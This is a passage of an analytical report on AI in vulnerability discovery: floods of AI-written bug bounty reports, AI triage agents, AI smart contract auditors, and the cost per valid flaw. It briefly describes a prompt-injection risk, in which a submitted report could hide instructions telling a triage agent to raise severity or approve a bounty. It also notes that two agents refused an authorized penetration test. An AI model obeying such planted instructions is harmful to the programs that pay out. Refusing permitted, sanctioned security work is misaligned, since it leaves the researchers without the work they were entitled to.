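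Nextcloud, which makes software for storing and sharing files, suspended payments in April because of what it called a "massive increase of low-quality reports". According to Heise's *Due to AI*, it now accepts only reports that the sender has checked by hand and can support with screenshots, and treats the rest as spam. Mozilla stopped accepting reports about its websites on September 11, except for critical flaws, and plans to reopen the program in early 2027. Mozilla's *Web and Services Bug Bounty Program* gives no reason for the pause.

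### Volume and validity on the platforms

HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, 22% more than in the second and 130% more than a year before. XBOW had already sent about a thousand reports by June 2025, and 70% of the researchers in HackerOne's own survey that year used AI tools, according to BetaNews' *The rise of the ‘bionic hacker’*. Lee, HackerOne's vice president of operations, therefore cannot be right to call January a "human-only submission era". Lee dates the start of "AI-driven volume" to February, which is better understood as the month when AI began to dominate the volume.

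Other sources put the change slightly later. Bugcrowd, another large platform, told Computing that its submissions more than quadrupled over three weeks in March, and that most were false positives or low-quality. The curl project noticed the opposite change that month, from poor reports to good ones. The difference may be partly because curl had just stopped paying for reports, while many programs on Bugcrowd do pay.

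None of this shows whether the share of valid reports on HackerOne rose or fell. Lee writes that the ratio of useful reports to noise is improving, but gives no figure for any period. He reports that AI agents handle close to 50% of all reports, and that their job is to close clear cases of spam, duplicates, informative reports and reports that are not applicable. If the agents handle only such cases, little more than half of all reports at most can be both valid and new. The true share is probably lower, since people also reject some of the reports that reach them.

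HackerOne paid researchers 26% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, its chief executive, Kara Sprague, said in *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026). HackerOne's 2025 report had shown payments growing 13%, to $81 million. But the number of bug reports grew faster than payments. If it was double the previous year's level from February onward and unchanged in January, the half-year total rose by about 83%, and the average payment per report fell by almost a third.

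The average could have fallen even if reports did not get worse. Programs often pay bounties long after a report arrives, so some rewards for the spring's reports would not show up until later, and Sprague says payments grew faster in the third quarter. Programs may also have received more duplicates or paid less for each flaw. Lee says duplicates are especially common in programs that cover open-source code, because many researchers run AI tools on the same files. Sprague expects routine flaws to earn less as automated tools make them easier to find.

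HackerOne responded in stages to the surge. From April to June, it helped programs set minimum Signal scores and review their scope and rewards. From July to September, it began to require proof of identity from anyone reporting to a bounty program, though not to a vulnerability disclosure program, and gradually introduced automatic closing of reports. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent closed, a person reviews it. The program can also reopen the report.

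These measures seem to have kept the queue under control. In October, HackerOne processed about 2.4 times as many reports as a year earlier, a slightly larger increase than in reports received, and validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Lee says the agents are at least as accurate as human analysts on clear cases. He publishes no error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how many valid reports the agents close by mistake.

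### What "valid AI vulnerability reports" means

Sprague also said that "valid AI vulnerability reports" had risen 222%. This sounds like it measures how many real flaws AI systems find, and Help Net Security encouraged that reading by linking the phrase to an article about vulnerabilities AI had discovered.

The 222% figure almost certainly covers flaws in AI products, whoever found them. In the sentence containing that figure, Sprague also said that the number of programs with AI products in their scope had doubled in two years. HackerOne used similar wording the year before, when it announced rises of 210% in AI vulnerability reports and 540% in prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text an AI system reads (HackerOne, 2025). HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report* confirms that the 210% included prompt injection, so that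 figure also covered flaws in AI products.

In 2025, HackerOne separately counted over 560 valid reports sent by "autonomous agents". XBOW alone had 433 by late June 2025. If the periods match, XBOW accounted for about three-quarters of the total. People reviewed XBOW's reports before submission.

### An AI agent that checks reports

Some programs now use AI to sort reports written with AI's help. The software company Elastic received more than 1,390 reports through HackerOne in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Its monthly average was at least four times that of the previous two years. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, according to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, published in August 2026.

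HackerOne's AI filters the reports first. For each remaining report, an agent based on Claude summarizes the claim, checks whether the product and version are in scope, and scores the severity. Its most important task is to judge whether a realistic attacker would gain anything. If an attack requires an administrator's account, for example, the attacker may already have all the access the flaw would provide. A second agent then assesses the report before it sees the first agent's answer, and passes the case to a person if the two fundamentally disagree.

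The agents reject about 70% of reports at this stage. For the most promising of the rest, the system builds a temporary copy of Elastic's software and tries to reproduce the flaw. It succeeds about half the time. Elastic gives two different figures for how many reports are tested this way. One is about 30% of the total, and the other is 40% of those that pass the analysis, which would be 12% of the total. The tests would therefore confirm between 6% and 15% of the reports that reach the agents.

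A typical report costs about $2 to process. Elastic developed its rules using 3,317 old reports with known outcomes. On 764 of these reports, the system's decision matched the human one 85% of the time.

That rate is less impressive than it looks because most reports are invalid. If people had rejected 70% of the 764, an agent that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Elastic also reports a precision of 68% on a smaller sample, which presumably means that people had rejected about a third of the reports the agent would have accepted. The 764 may include reports that Elastic used to improve the rules, in which case the agent could do worse on new ones. Elastic planned to publish results from live use once it had enough data.

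At Elastic, a person still makes the final decision on every report. The agent cannot reply to a researcher or close a report by itself, partly because a report could contain hidden instructions to raise its severity or approve a bounty. Splunk, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, also uses AI to help assess reports and leaves the decision to people. Both companies found that a general model needed detailed knowledge of their products. Many reports to Elastic, for instance, describe features that work as intended, such as a tool that sends requests to other servers because a customer configured it to.

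## Bots and AI auditors in smart contract audit contests

Code4rena, which runs contests to find flaws in smart contracts, prepared for large numbers of AI-written reports nearly three years before curl closed its bug bounty. It first banned reports that seemed to be AI-written, then reserved the first hour of each contest for automated tools.

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. Many smart contracts hold money. A lending contract, for example, takes deposits and pays out loans according to its code, without a bank employee approving the payments. An attacker who finds a flaw in the code may be able to make the contract pay them directly, and the payment is hard to reverse. Someone who breaks into an ordinary website may instead have to sell stolen data or extort the owner to make money.

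Smart contracts routinely hold more than $100 billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). Zellic's *Introducing V12* lists several thefts through flaws that earlier audits had missed, including $5 million in March 2025 through code from the trading service 1inch and $31 million from the exchange MonoX in 2021. AI systems can carry out such attacks too. When Anthropic tested ten models on copies of 405 contracts, together they produced working exploits for 207 (51%). Developers therefore try to have their code reviewed before launch, sometimes through a contest.

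### From opening to judging

Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (2024) describes how an audit contest works. A project publishes its contracts and promises a prize pool. Reviewers submit findings for a couple of weeks, and the organizers divide the pool based on how severe and how rare each finding is. Anyone could register at Code4rena, where an average contest had more than 100 reviewers, according to Code4rena's *Competitions*.

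After a Code4rena contest closed, the project's developers commented on the findings, and a judge decided which were valid and how severe they were. The developers and experienced reviewers then had 48 hours to check the judge's decisions before Code4rena calculated the awards. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, a poor report earned nothing and lowered its sender's accuracy score. Two findings counted as duplicates if they shared a root cause, meaning one reasonable fix would remove both.

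Sherlock added a lead reviewer, who received a fixed fee to examine the whole codebase and later check the fixes. In a contest on code from the project Symbiotic, Sherlock offered $50,900 in prizes, $37,500 for the lead reviewer and $9,000 for the lead judge. A high-severity flaw counted as much as five medium ones there, but flaws in two less important parts of the code counted a tenth as much as usual.

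### The same flaw with one finder and with five

Code4rena's *Awarding* gives the formula for dividing the prize pool. Each person who reports a high-severity flaw receives this many shares, where n is the number of people who reported it:

shares = 10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ ÷ n

For a medium flaw, the number is 3 instead of 10. The judge also chooses one report of each flaw to publish, and the writer of that report receives 30% more. The table applies these rules to an invented contest with a $50,000 pool for high and medium flaws, where all the other findings add up to 87 shares.

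| | One finder | Five finders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares for the chosen report | 13 | 1.36 |
| Shares for each other report | | 1.04 |
| Value of one share | $500 | $540 |
| Payment for the chosen report | $6,500 | $733 |
| Payment for each other report | | $564 |
| Total paid for the flaw | $6,500 | $2,990 |

If five finders report the same flaw on Code4rena, they split the reward, which also shrinks by 15% with each additional finder. Code4rena chose this formula partly to stop people from reporting one flaw through several accounts. Cantina, another contest platform, penalizes duplicates less. It divides the 10 points for a high-severity flaw by 1 + 0.8 × (n − 1), where n is the number of finders, so each of five finders would receive about 2.4 points. Together they would receive about 11.9 points, slightly more than the 10 a single finder would get, so this formula alone would not discourage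 extra accounts.

Both formulas penalize anyone who runs the same tools as everyone else. In one Code4rena example, the only finder of a high-severity flaw receives $4,799, while 19 people who all reported another flaw receive at most $22 each. But Code4rena also set aside 10% of the pool for whoever had the most valid findings, with extra weight for severe ones. Someone whose automated tool found many common flaws could compete for that bonus.

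### Code4rena's bot races

Code4rena lifted its ban on AI-written reports in 2023, after deciding that the ban did not suit a community that otherwise welcomed new technology. The company still worried about being overwhelmed by such reports, as the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld had been by machine-written stories, so it created the bot race. Teams qualified by having their bots review a codebase within an hour, and judges admitted the best 20. From April 27, 2023, Code4rena reserved the first hour of each contest for the bots.

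Code4rena's staff graded each bot's report A, B or C for quality, validity and thoroughness. Up to 10% of the prize pool went to the race, and the best report earned a 30% bonus. Code4rena shared that report with the human reviewers within 24 hours and did not pay them for anything in it. Code4rena's *Historical info* explains that reviewers had all been documenting the same easy flaws. Judges had to read every copy, and the duplicates took prize money away from rarer findings. The duplicate rule also applied to bots' findings, so a reviewer could not claim one by describing another consequence of the same mistake.

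Code4rena says only that the bots caught common, "low-hanging" issues. Although it presented the races as a response to AI, at least some of the bots were static analyzers, which check code for known patterns without running it. Such tools typically catch ignored error messages, missing checks on an address, and wasteful operations that raise transaction fees. They are much less likely to detect a flawed rule, such as one that lets customers withdraw too much, when the contract implements it correctly.

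One participant wrote in *coypu*, the description of an open-source analyzer for the races, that bot developers had no reason to share their tools because Code4rena published only the winner's results. Code4rena had tried to prevent this. If several teams sent very similar reports, it favored the team that had contributed the most code to the open-source tools they used. Code4rena had paused the races by April 30, 2024.

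### V12 in live contests

Zellic, a security firm that bought Code4rena in 2024, has published the most detailed results for an AI auditor in live contests. Its system, V12, combines language models with static analysis. In 2025, Zellic entered it in six contests on Cantina, Sherlock and HackenProof, where outside judges decided whether its findings were valid. Zellic left out Code4rena because it owned the platform and had already run V12 on many of the projects there.

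| Outcome | V12's findings |
|---|---|
| High severity | 2 |
| Medium severity | 2 |
| Low severity | 4 |
| Informational | 9 |
| Rejected for formatting | 3 |
| Out of scope | 2 |
| Not explained | 3 |
| Total | 25 |

Judges accepted 17 of the 25 findings (68%), but rated only four (16%) as high or medium severity, the levels that bring most of the prize money. Zellic lists no false reports, but the outcomes it gives cover only 22 findings, and some or all of the other three may have been false. Zellic says the three findings with formatting errors were otherwise of high severity, which would bring the high-severity total to five, but no judge confirmed this.

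Zellic says that V12 found every flaw without special prompts or human help, and that people only reformatted the reports. Human competitors often appeal when judges lower a finding's severity, but Zellic's staff did not, so the results may slightly understate what V12 found.

Many other competitors found the flaws that V12 reported. V12 reported one of the two high-severity flaws in a Cantina contest, but so did 69 of the 323 researchers. Fifteen others matched V12's second high-severity finding, and 23 matched one of its medium-severity findings. Under Cantina's formula, these three findings would together earn about 1.1 points, while one medium-severity flaw that nobody else found would earn 3.

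Zellic gives V12's rank for only one contest, on HackenProof, where it came fifth of 50 with a single medium-severity flaw. That rank is better explained by how little the 45 participants below it found than by V12's skill. For comparison, the best researcher on Sherlock in 2025, known as 0xSimao, won seven of the 13 contests he entered.

Zellic thinks its V12 system matches or exceeds most junior auditors and some audit firms, but that the best people still far outperform the best AI. Based on more than 1,000 of its own audits, it estimates that 70% of flaws, including among the most severe, are coding mistakes. It says language models are good at finding these mistakes but struggle with errors in a project's design or business logic.

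### General-purpose models and mixed teams

General-purpose agents did much worse in a test by Cecuro (2026), which sells a specialized AI auditor. Cecuro ran five agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, without custom tools or special prompts, on the code of three live contests on Sherlock and Code4rena. The agents produced 93 findings, and Cecuro reports that none was valid.

Cecuro sells the alternative, so it benefits from that result. The result is still surprising, given the same model's success with Firefox. One likely reason is that a browser flaw often causes a crash, while judging whether a contract pays out too much requires knowing what its developers intended, and an agent can easily misread their intent.

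Human auditors have also complained about false reports. SRLabs' *Enhancing our code audits with AI* estimates that around 80% of the findings from its AI tools were false, even with carefully written prompts. All the tools missed most of the critical flaws that the firm's auditors found, but they caught a handful of real flaws, some of them serious, that the auditors would otherwise have overlooked.

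By 2026, AI auditors seem to have become much more competitive. In August, Sherlock introduced Audit Engine, a format in which general-purpose models, specialized AI auditors and human researchers with their own AI tools review the same code. It had tested the format on Heimdall V2, part of the software behind the Polygon blockchain, with a prize pool of at least $100,000. More than 200 participants, including over 20 AI auditors, produced 217 valid findings.

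Sherlock reports that AI auditors were among the participants that found the largest shares of the valid flaws, although none came close to finding them all. It has not published a ranking or said how many of the 217 findings came from AI auditors. The human researchers also used AI, so even a full ranking would not cleanly compare people with machines. Sherlock also has a commercial interest in concluding that no single tool is enough, because it sells the combination.

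### Tests on old contests

Developers more often test their AI auditors on contests that have already ended, and these tests produce much better results. For example, *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that Heimdallr, a research system unrelated to Polygon's Heimdall, detected up to 92% of the flaws in past contests and would have ranked 19th among 548 human auditors.

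Platforms publish the findings after a contest, so a language model tested on old contests may have read the answers during training. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, raised this objection to EVMbench, a set of test problems that OpenAI and its partners built mostly from old Code4rena contests. The firm also judged that four flaws listed as high-severity in EVMbench could not be exploited, so a model that correctly ignored them would lose points.

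On EVMbench, the best AI agents detected about 45% of the flaws and exploited 72% of a smaller selection. Researchers at the security firm BlockSec repeated the evaluation and concluded that EVMbench overstated AI's ability to replace human auditors, according to The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'*.

The results also vary with who runs the test. Zellic reports that V12 found 18 of the 22 high-severity flaws (82%) in five past contests. But when Ackee, a competitor, tested V12 on 94 high and critical flaws from past contests, it found only 41 (44%). Ackee's own system, Wake Arena, found 63. GPT-5.2 also found 41 without a specialized auditing system, and Claude Opus 4.5 found 21.

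Different contests probably explain part of the gap between 82% and 44%, but Zellic also matched findings generously. In one contest, people found that a signature for claiming rewards on one blockchain also worked on others. Zellic credits V12 with finding this flaw, although V12 reported a similar weakness in a different function, which checks signatures for creating digital art. Fixing one function would not necessarily fix the other, so a Code4rena judge might have treated them as separate flaws.

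Another firm, Pashov, tested a set of instructions for AI agents on an old contest with about 100 human participants. 0xfirefist writes on the firm's blog that the AI found 14 of the 17 known flaws in less than 20 minutes, while the best human participant had found eight in eight days. The team had arrived at these instructions after more than 150 runs with different approaches. If some of those runs used the same contest, the team may have tuned the instructions to its known flaws.

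These figures are shares of the known flaws, so they do not account for false reports. A tool can find more of the known flaws by reporting every suspicion, but someone then has to check each report. False reports are also hard to measure in old contests, because a real flaw that no competitor noticed would not be on the list of correct answers.

Sherlock's own AI auditor has a further advantage in such tests. Sherlock's *Web3 Audit Benchmark* compared the auditor with ChatGPT and Claude on code from a September 2024 contest. In an interview on Sherlock's website about the second version of the system, a speaker named Berndt said that every audit and contest feeds back into the model. The auditor may therefore have learned from the contest used in the comparison.

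### What the platforms changed

After launching V12, Zellic planned to run it on the code in every Code4rena contest and bar competitors from claiming its findings. Zellic wanted to discourage AI spam and direct people towards harder flaws. The bot races had the same main rule, but they used competing bots, whereas V12 was one tool chosen by the platform's owner. At least one contest seems to have followed the plan. *Pipeline vs Zellic V12*, an anonymous comparison of V12 with another AI auditor, reports that the code for a January 2026 contest on the Olas project included a file of V12's findings.

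The rule would also have made it harder to earn money with a similar tool. For example, if Zellic had published V12's four high and medium findings from the live contests in advance, no one else could have earned anything for them.

In 2025, Code4rena stopped charging platform fees, allowed projects to require a working demonstration of each flaw, and began judging findings while a contest was still open. Requiring a demonstration gives competitors a reason to test suspected flaws before submitting them, much as XBOW's validators test its findings.

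Code4rena announced in May 2026 that it would shut down. Immunefi, which runs bug bounties for blockchain projects, agreed to take over Code4rena's clients and researchers, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’*. TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision* does not blame AI and mentions only a difficult period for decentralized finance (loans, exchanges and other financial services that run on smart contracts). Code4rena had also been giving up its fees, and Zellic earned its money from private audits.

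Cantina advised developers to take triage more seriously. Its *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* recommends describing each problem precisely and adding a test that reproduces it. Sherlock has automated more of this work with Audit Engine, in which an AI system judges the findings and groups duplicates before they reach the client. In the earlier interview, Berndt still expected people to do the triage and weigh a flaw's technical severity against its effect on the business.

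Sherlock first presented Audit Engine as an addition to its contests, but by October 2026 its documentation listed the contest pages under a heading that marked them as deprecated and replaced by Audit Engine. Audit Engine measures each participant on more than 20 points, including how many findings were valid and how many no other participant reported. Most claims about AI auditors lack these figures, but Sherlock delivers them to the client whose code it reviewed.

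## What a valid vulnerability costs

FireCompass advertised its HackerOne results as the work of a $5,000 monthly budget, and DARPA put the cost of a successful task in its contest at about $152. Neither figure is the cost of a valid vulnerability, which requires this calculation:

cost per valid vulnerability = (compute + infrastructure + staff time) ÷ valid, distinct findings

Compute means the fees for language models, and infrastructure means the servers and other services used in a search. Staff time includes the hours people spend picking targets, watching the system or checking its findings. A finding is valid if the software's owner or an independent judge confirms it. "Distinct" means each flaw counts once, so duplicates add only to the costs.

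Suppose a company runs its agent 200 times on other firms' software. It pays $6,000 for language models, $1,000 for servers and $3,000 for 50 hours of staff time. Ten runs each produce a valid new finding, four produce duplicates, and the rest produce nothing useful. Building the agent cost $500,000.

| What the company counts | Calculation | Cost per finding |
|---|---|---|
| All running costs, new findings only | $10,000 ÷ 10 | $1,000 |
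| Duplicates as findings | $10,000 ÷ 14 | $714 |
| No staff time | $7,000 ÷ 10 | $700 |
| Only the model fees for the ten successful runs | $300 ÷ 10 | $30 |
| Development as well as running costs | $510,000 ÷ 10 | $51,000 |

The $30 figure is of little use because nobody knows beforehand which ten runs will succeed. Counting duplicates makes sense for a company planning to test its own unreleased software, since no outsider could have reported the flaws first. Development costs matter to an investor, but the development cost per finding falls with every later search.

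### FireCompass's $5,000 a month

Three months at $5,000 a month cost $15,000, or about $790 for each of the 19 reports that programs accepted from FireCompass. If its 58 duplicates also count as real finds, the cost falls to about $195 per find. Programs had not yet ruled on another 18 reports. If they accepted those at the same rate as the reports they had already decided, the cost per accepted report would fall to about $700.

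All of these results depend on what the $5,000 includes. FireCompass says in its press release that the money covers AI tokens, cloud services and human oversight, but in its blog post it calls the same sum a "compute budget". It uses similar wording in another post about the risks and costs of AI testing.

The difference matters because FireCompass paid for one shift of human review a day. At $60 an hour, roughly what an average US penetration tester earns, $5,000 buys 83 hours. An eight-hour shift every weekday takes about 173 hours a month, so the budget could not have covered it even if the models and servers had been free.

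If the $5,000 covered only computing, 13 weeks of full-time review would add $31,200. Each accepted report would then cost about $2,430, and each valid finding, counting duplicates, about $600. These figures may be too high. FireCompass sent little more than two reports per working day, and its reviewers may have worked part-time, had other work as well or been paid less. Neither estimate includes the cost of developing the agent, which FireCompass also sells to customers.

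FireCompass compares its monthly budget with the price of a manual penetration test, which it puts at $2,400 to $10,000 per application. But the client chooses the application for a manual test, while FireCompass's agent could move between programs and look for newly added targets. FireCompass also doesn't say how many valid flaws a manual test usually finds, so there is little support for its suggestion that the cost of finding a real vulnerability has fallen by an order of magnitude.

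### Where DARPA's $152 comes from

The $152 in Carney's presentation is the cost of one successful task, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. In its announcement, DARPA shortened this to the cost "per competition task".

The ACTION AI Institute, a research institute whose director advises the finalist Shellphish, describes $152 on its university website as the average cost to identify and patch a vulnerability. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* attributes the same reading to Carney himself. But a system that proved a flaw and patched it had two successes, or three if it also bundled the proof with the patch, so even by DARPA's own count, finding and patching one flaw would cost about $300 to $460.

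DARPA's figure of $152 per success also implies a surprisingly high number of successes, about 2,360 for the teams' total spending of $359,000. Zhang and colleagues list only 590 submissions that counted towards accuracy, of which about 430 were correct. Dividing the same spending by 430 gives about $830 per success.

The most likely explanation is duplicates, which Zhang and colleagues leave out. Lacrosse's system sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. If DARPA counted all of these as successes, one malfunctioning system produced half the total and halved the apparent cost. DARPA has not published the calculation, so this is only a guess.

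The number of distinct flaws is much better documented. The spending comes to about $5,000 per flaw using DARPA's first count of 54 planted flaws and 18 real ones, or about $4,500 using Zhang and colleagues' count of 25 real flaws. The systems patched 43 planted flaws and 12 real ones, so each patched flaw cost about $6,500, more than 40 times the figure on the institute's website.

These averages are high partly because seven teams searched the same code. The next table shows each team's spending per correct submission. Both columns use the team's full spending because the published figures do not separate search costs from patching costs.

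| Team | Spending | Per correct proof | Per correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | $2,400 | $3,330 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | $1,410 | $2,080 |
| Theori | $31,800 | $940 | $1,590 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | $2,690 | $5,390 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | $2,060 | $5,250 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | $970 | $13,270 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

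Theori paid the least for a correct patch, but it also submitted 43 incorrect ones, which in ordinary use would cost maintainers time to review. (Theori's cost per point was $151, which resembles DARPA's figure only by coincidence.)

Running only Team Atlanta's system would have cost $103,300 and found 43 flaws. The other six teams spent another $252,000 and raised the total to 79, or about $7,000 per additional flaw. That figure is more relevant than the average cost per flaw to a maintainer who already uses one system and is considering more.

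These figures exclude development. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that each finalist received $2 million to refine its system for the final. The total of $14 million is about 40 times what the teams spent during the scored round. Including it would raise the cost per distinct flaw to more than $180,000. Attributing the whole amount to six days of use would be unfair, because the systems have since found more flaws, but the development it funded explains how the search could run without any staff time.

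Failed runs can also change the cost per flaw. According to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*, the team's system spent about $1,000 in the first round and found and patched a flaw in each of the two challenges. That is about $500 per flaw, roughly a quarter of what the team paid per correct patch in the scored final. This figure excludes the second round, in which the system "crashed hard".

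### Bounties, wages and hours

DARPA contrasted its $152 cost with bug bounties, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a bounty is the price a program pays for a flaw, not the cost of finding it, and the program pays the same amount however long the researcher took.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours on each of five programs and earns a single bounty of $2,000. At $60 an hour, her 100 hours are worth $6,000. One program pays her $2,000, and the other four pay nothing for the 80 hours she spent on them. Companies can also accept a loss, as XBOW did.

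YesWeHack's *They said AI would kill Bug Bounty. The data says otherwise* argues that customers of penetration tests and AI security tools pay for the process, not the outcomes. YesWeHack has an interest in that argument because it runs a bug bounty platform. But it is right that someone has to bear the cost of unsuccessful searches, and in a bug bounty that is the researcher.

DARPA's range is too wide for a useful average. The average is clearer for Sherlock's test of its Audit Engine on the Heimdall V2 code. Each of the 217 valid findings cost about $460, if Sherlock paid out exactly $100,000 and counted every flaw once. If each of the more than 200 participants had spent only ten hours on the code, their time at $60 an hour would have been worth over $120,000, more than the prize pool.

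Reading the reports also costs money, which the programs pay rather than FireCompass. A senior engineer at Elastic needs 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report, and programs ruled on about seven FireCompass reports for every one they accepted. Even at $60 an hour, which is probably low for a senior engineer, the programs would have spent $210 to $420 on reading for each accepted report.

Fixing a vulnerability can cost more than paying the bounty or reading the report. Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025* puts the engineering effort for a fix at 6 to 40 hours per vulnerability, or $360 to $2,400 at the same hourly rate. The patches in DARPA's contest are better compared with this range than with a bounty, which does not pay for a repair. The cheapest team's $1,590 per correct patch falls within the range, although it also covers finding the flaw.

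### Professional testers and agents on one network

The best direct comparison of costs is *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, late 2025). A group led by Stanford researchers had ten professionals and several AI agents search for vulnerabilities in the computer science networks of a large research university, which were in daily use and had about 8,000 machines. All of them started with the access of an ordinary student.

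The researchers paid each professional a flat $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that divides the work among sub-agents, so it can investigate several machines at once. A separate module checks whether findings are relevant and reproducible before submission. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, but only findings from the first ten hours counted.

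One version used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout and cost $291 in model fees, or $18.21 an hour. The other combined models from several companies and cost $944, or $59 an hour. It came second overall in a ranking that rewarded both severe and technically difficult findings. Lin and colleagues compare these rates with the average US salary for a penetration tester, $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour.

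The table shows the cost per valid finding because an hourly rate does not account for how much a tester or an agent finds in an hour.

| Participants | Valid findings | Cost counted | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | $291 | $49 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 of 11 | $944 | $105 |
| Ten professionals at the flat fee | 69 of 71 | $20,000 | $290 |
| Ten professionals at $60 an hour for ten hours | 69 of 71 | $6,000 | $87 |

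At the average wage, the professionals cost less per valid finding than the better version of ARTEMIS and more than the other version. They needed about an hour and a half per finding. The two who found the most had 13 valid findings each, at about $46 per finding, slightly less than the cheapest agent. But a client would pay a security firm more than the wage, because the wage leaves out benefits, overheads and profit.

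The professionals' 69 findings described 49 distinct flaws, because several people reported the same ones. Counting each flaw once raises the cost per flaw to $408 at the flat fee or $122 at the average wage. Comparing those higher figures with the cost of a single agent run would be unfair, because a single run doesn't include duplicate reports from other testers.

The table overstates ARTEMIS's cost because it includes model fees for six hours in which findings did not count. With only ten hours of fees, the two versions cost about $30 and $66 per valid finding.

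But it also leaves out the people who supervised the agents. A member of the research team watched each run throughout, ready to stop it, while someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. Paying just one observer $60 an hour would add $960 to a 16-hour run and raise the cost of both versions to about $210 per valid finding. An experienced operator might need less supervision, but the savings from a cheap agent depend on how much supervision the owner of a live network is willing to give up.

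The six other agents did worse than the better version of ARTEMIS. Claude Code and a research system called MAPTA refused the task, and a third agent stalled early on. The remaining three had four valid findings each. Someone who has to discover by trial which agent works would pay for these runs too. (The $96.32 agent run at the campus contest left out such costs too.)

Lin and colleagues caution that their sample was too small for reliable statistical tests. The university's IT staff knew about the study and let through some actions they would normally have blocked. The cost figures are also for 2025 models.

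### Searches of open-source code in 2026

Anthropic's researchers published two costs that include failed runs. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the model first ranked a project's files by how likely they were to contain flaws. The researchers then started many copies of an agent and told each to focus on a different file. Finally, another agent checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

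A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. They uncovered a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since no one could have known in advance which run would find it.

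If "several dozen" means 36 to 60, the search cost at most $330 to $560 per finding. The cost per valid vulnerability is unclear because Carlini and colleagues do not say how many of the findings OpenBSD's developers accepted.

Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost about $10,000. By publication, developers had fixed at least three of the flaws these runs found, which puts the cost of the runs at no more than about $3,300 per fixed flaw. Many other flaws were still going through disclosure, so that figure should fall as developers confirm and fix more of them.

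These figures cover the search but not human review. Anthropic hired professional contractors to check every report by hand before sending it to a project, and Carlini and colleagues do not give the cost. If a contractor earned $60 an hour and needed two hours per finding, review would cost $120 per finding, including those that turned out to be wrong.

According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Anthropic also turned a known flaw in the Linux kernel into a working attack for less than $2,000. This is the cost of exploiting a flaw, not of finding one, so it should not be added to or compared with the figures for OpenBSD and FFmpeg.

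Even less information has been published about spending on larger campaigns. Anthropic reported that the internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, with fewer false alarms than Cloudflare's team expects from human testers. Anthropic did not say how much Cloudflare spent on models or how many hours its engineers needed to check the results.

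## Severity, type of flaw and choice of targets

A low cost per vulnerability means less if most vulnerabilities are minor, or if they were found on websites that few other people have searched. XBOW published severity ratings for 885 of its HackerOne reports from the 90 days up to late June 2025.

| Severity | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 54 | 6% |
| High | 242 | 27% |
| Medium | 524 | 59% |
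| Low | 65 | 7% |

A third of the severity ratings on XBOW's reports were high or critical. XBOW writes that program owners assigned them, but HackerOne's *Severity* explains that the researcher often assigns the first rating. A program has little reason to correct the severity of a report it rejects, so the ratings on rejected reports may be XBOW's own.

At least 294 of the 885 rated reports must have been duplicates or closed as informative or not applicable. Programs had accepted only 433 of XBOW's reports and 158 were still undecided, which leaves 294 even if all 591 fell within the 90 days. XBOW had only 208 duplicates, so programs or XBOW itself had closed at least 86 of the rated reports for other reasons.

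XBOW does not break down the ratings by outcome, so the share of accepted reports rated high or critical could be anywhere from zero to 68%. It would be 68% if all 296 high and critical ratings belonged to accepted reports. Neither extreme is likely, but the published figures don't narrow the range.

For a rough comparison, *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026) collected the 200 most upvoted public HackerOne reports on access control from 2021 to early 2026. Of these, 33% were of high or critical severity, the same share as XBOW's findings. This doesn't show that XBOW's findings were as serious as a typical researcher's, because readers probably upvote striking reports and access control was not XBOW's main type of flaw.

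### Flaws that a machine can confirm

Most of XBOW's valid findings were probably cross-site scripting. According to Williams's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, hackbots sent HackerOne more than 1,100 reports. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of those were cross-site scripting. The data come from HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, so XBOW's 1,044 reports must account for most of the hackbot reports.

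HackerOne counted over 560 valid reports from all hackbots combined, so only about 120 were for flaws other than cross-site scripting. In its post, XBOW lists eight other types and calls the range a "full spectrum", but most must have been rare. The severity figures are consistent with this, because a typical cross-site scripting flaw requires a victim to open a link and is rated medium.

The 78% may partly reflect which flaws XBOW looked for. The company says it focused on specific types of flaw on HackerOne, and cross-site scripting is one of the types its validators could test directly.

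In HackerOne's August 2025 announcement of the separate leaderboards, Prins named four types of flaw on which hackbots did consistently well. Each type has an effect that software can observe.

| Type of flaw | What an attacker can do | What a machine can observe |
|---|---|---|
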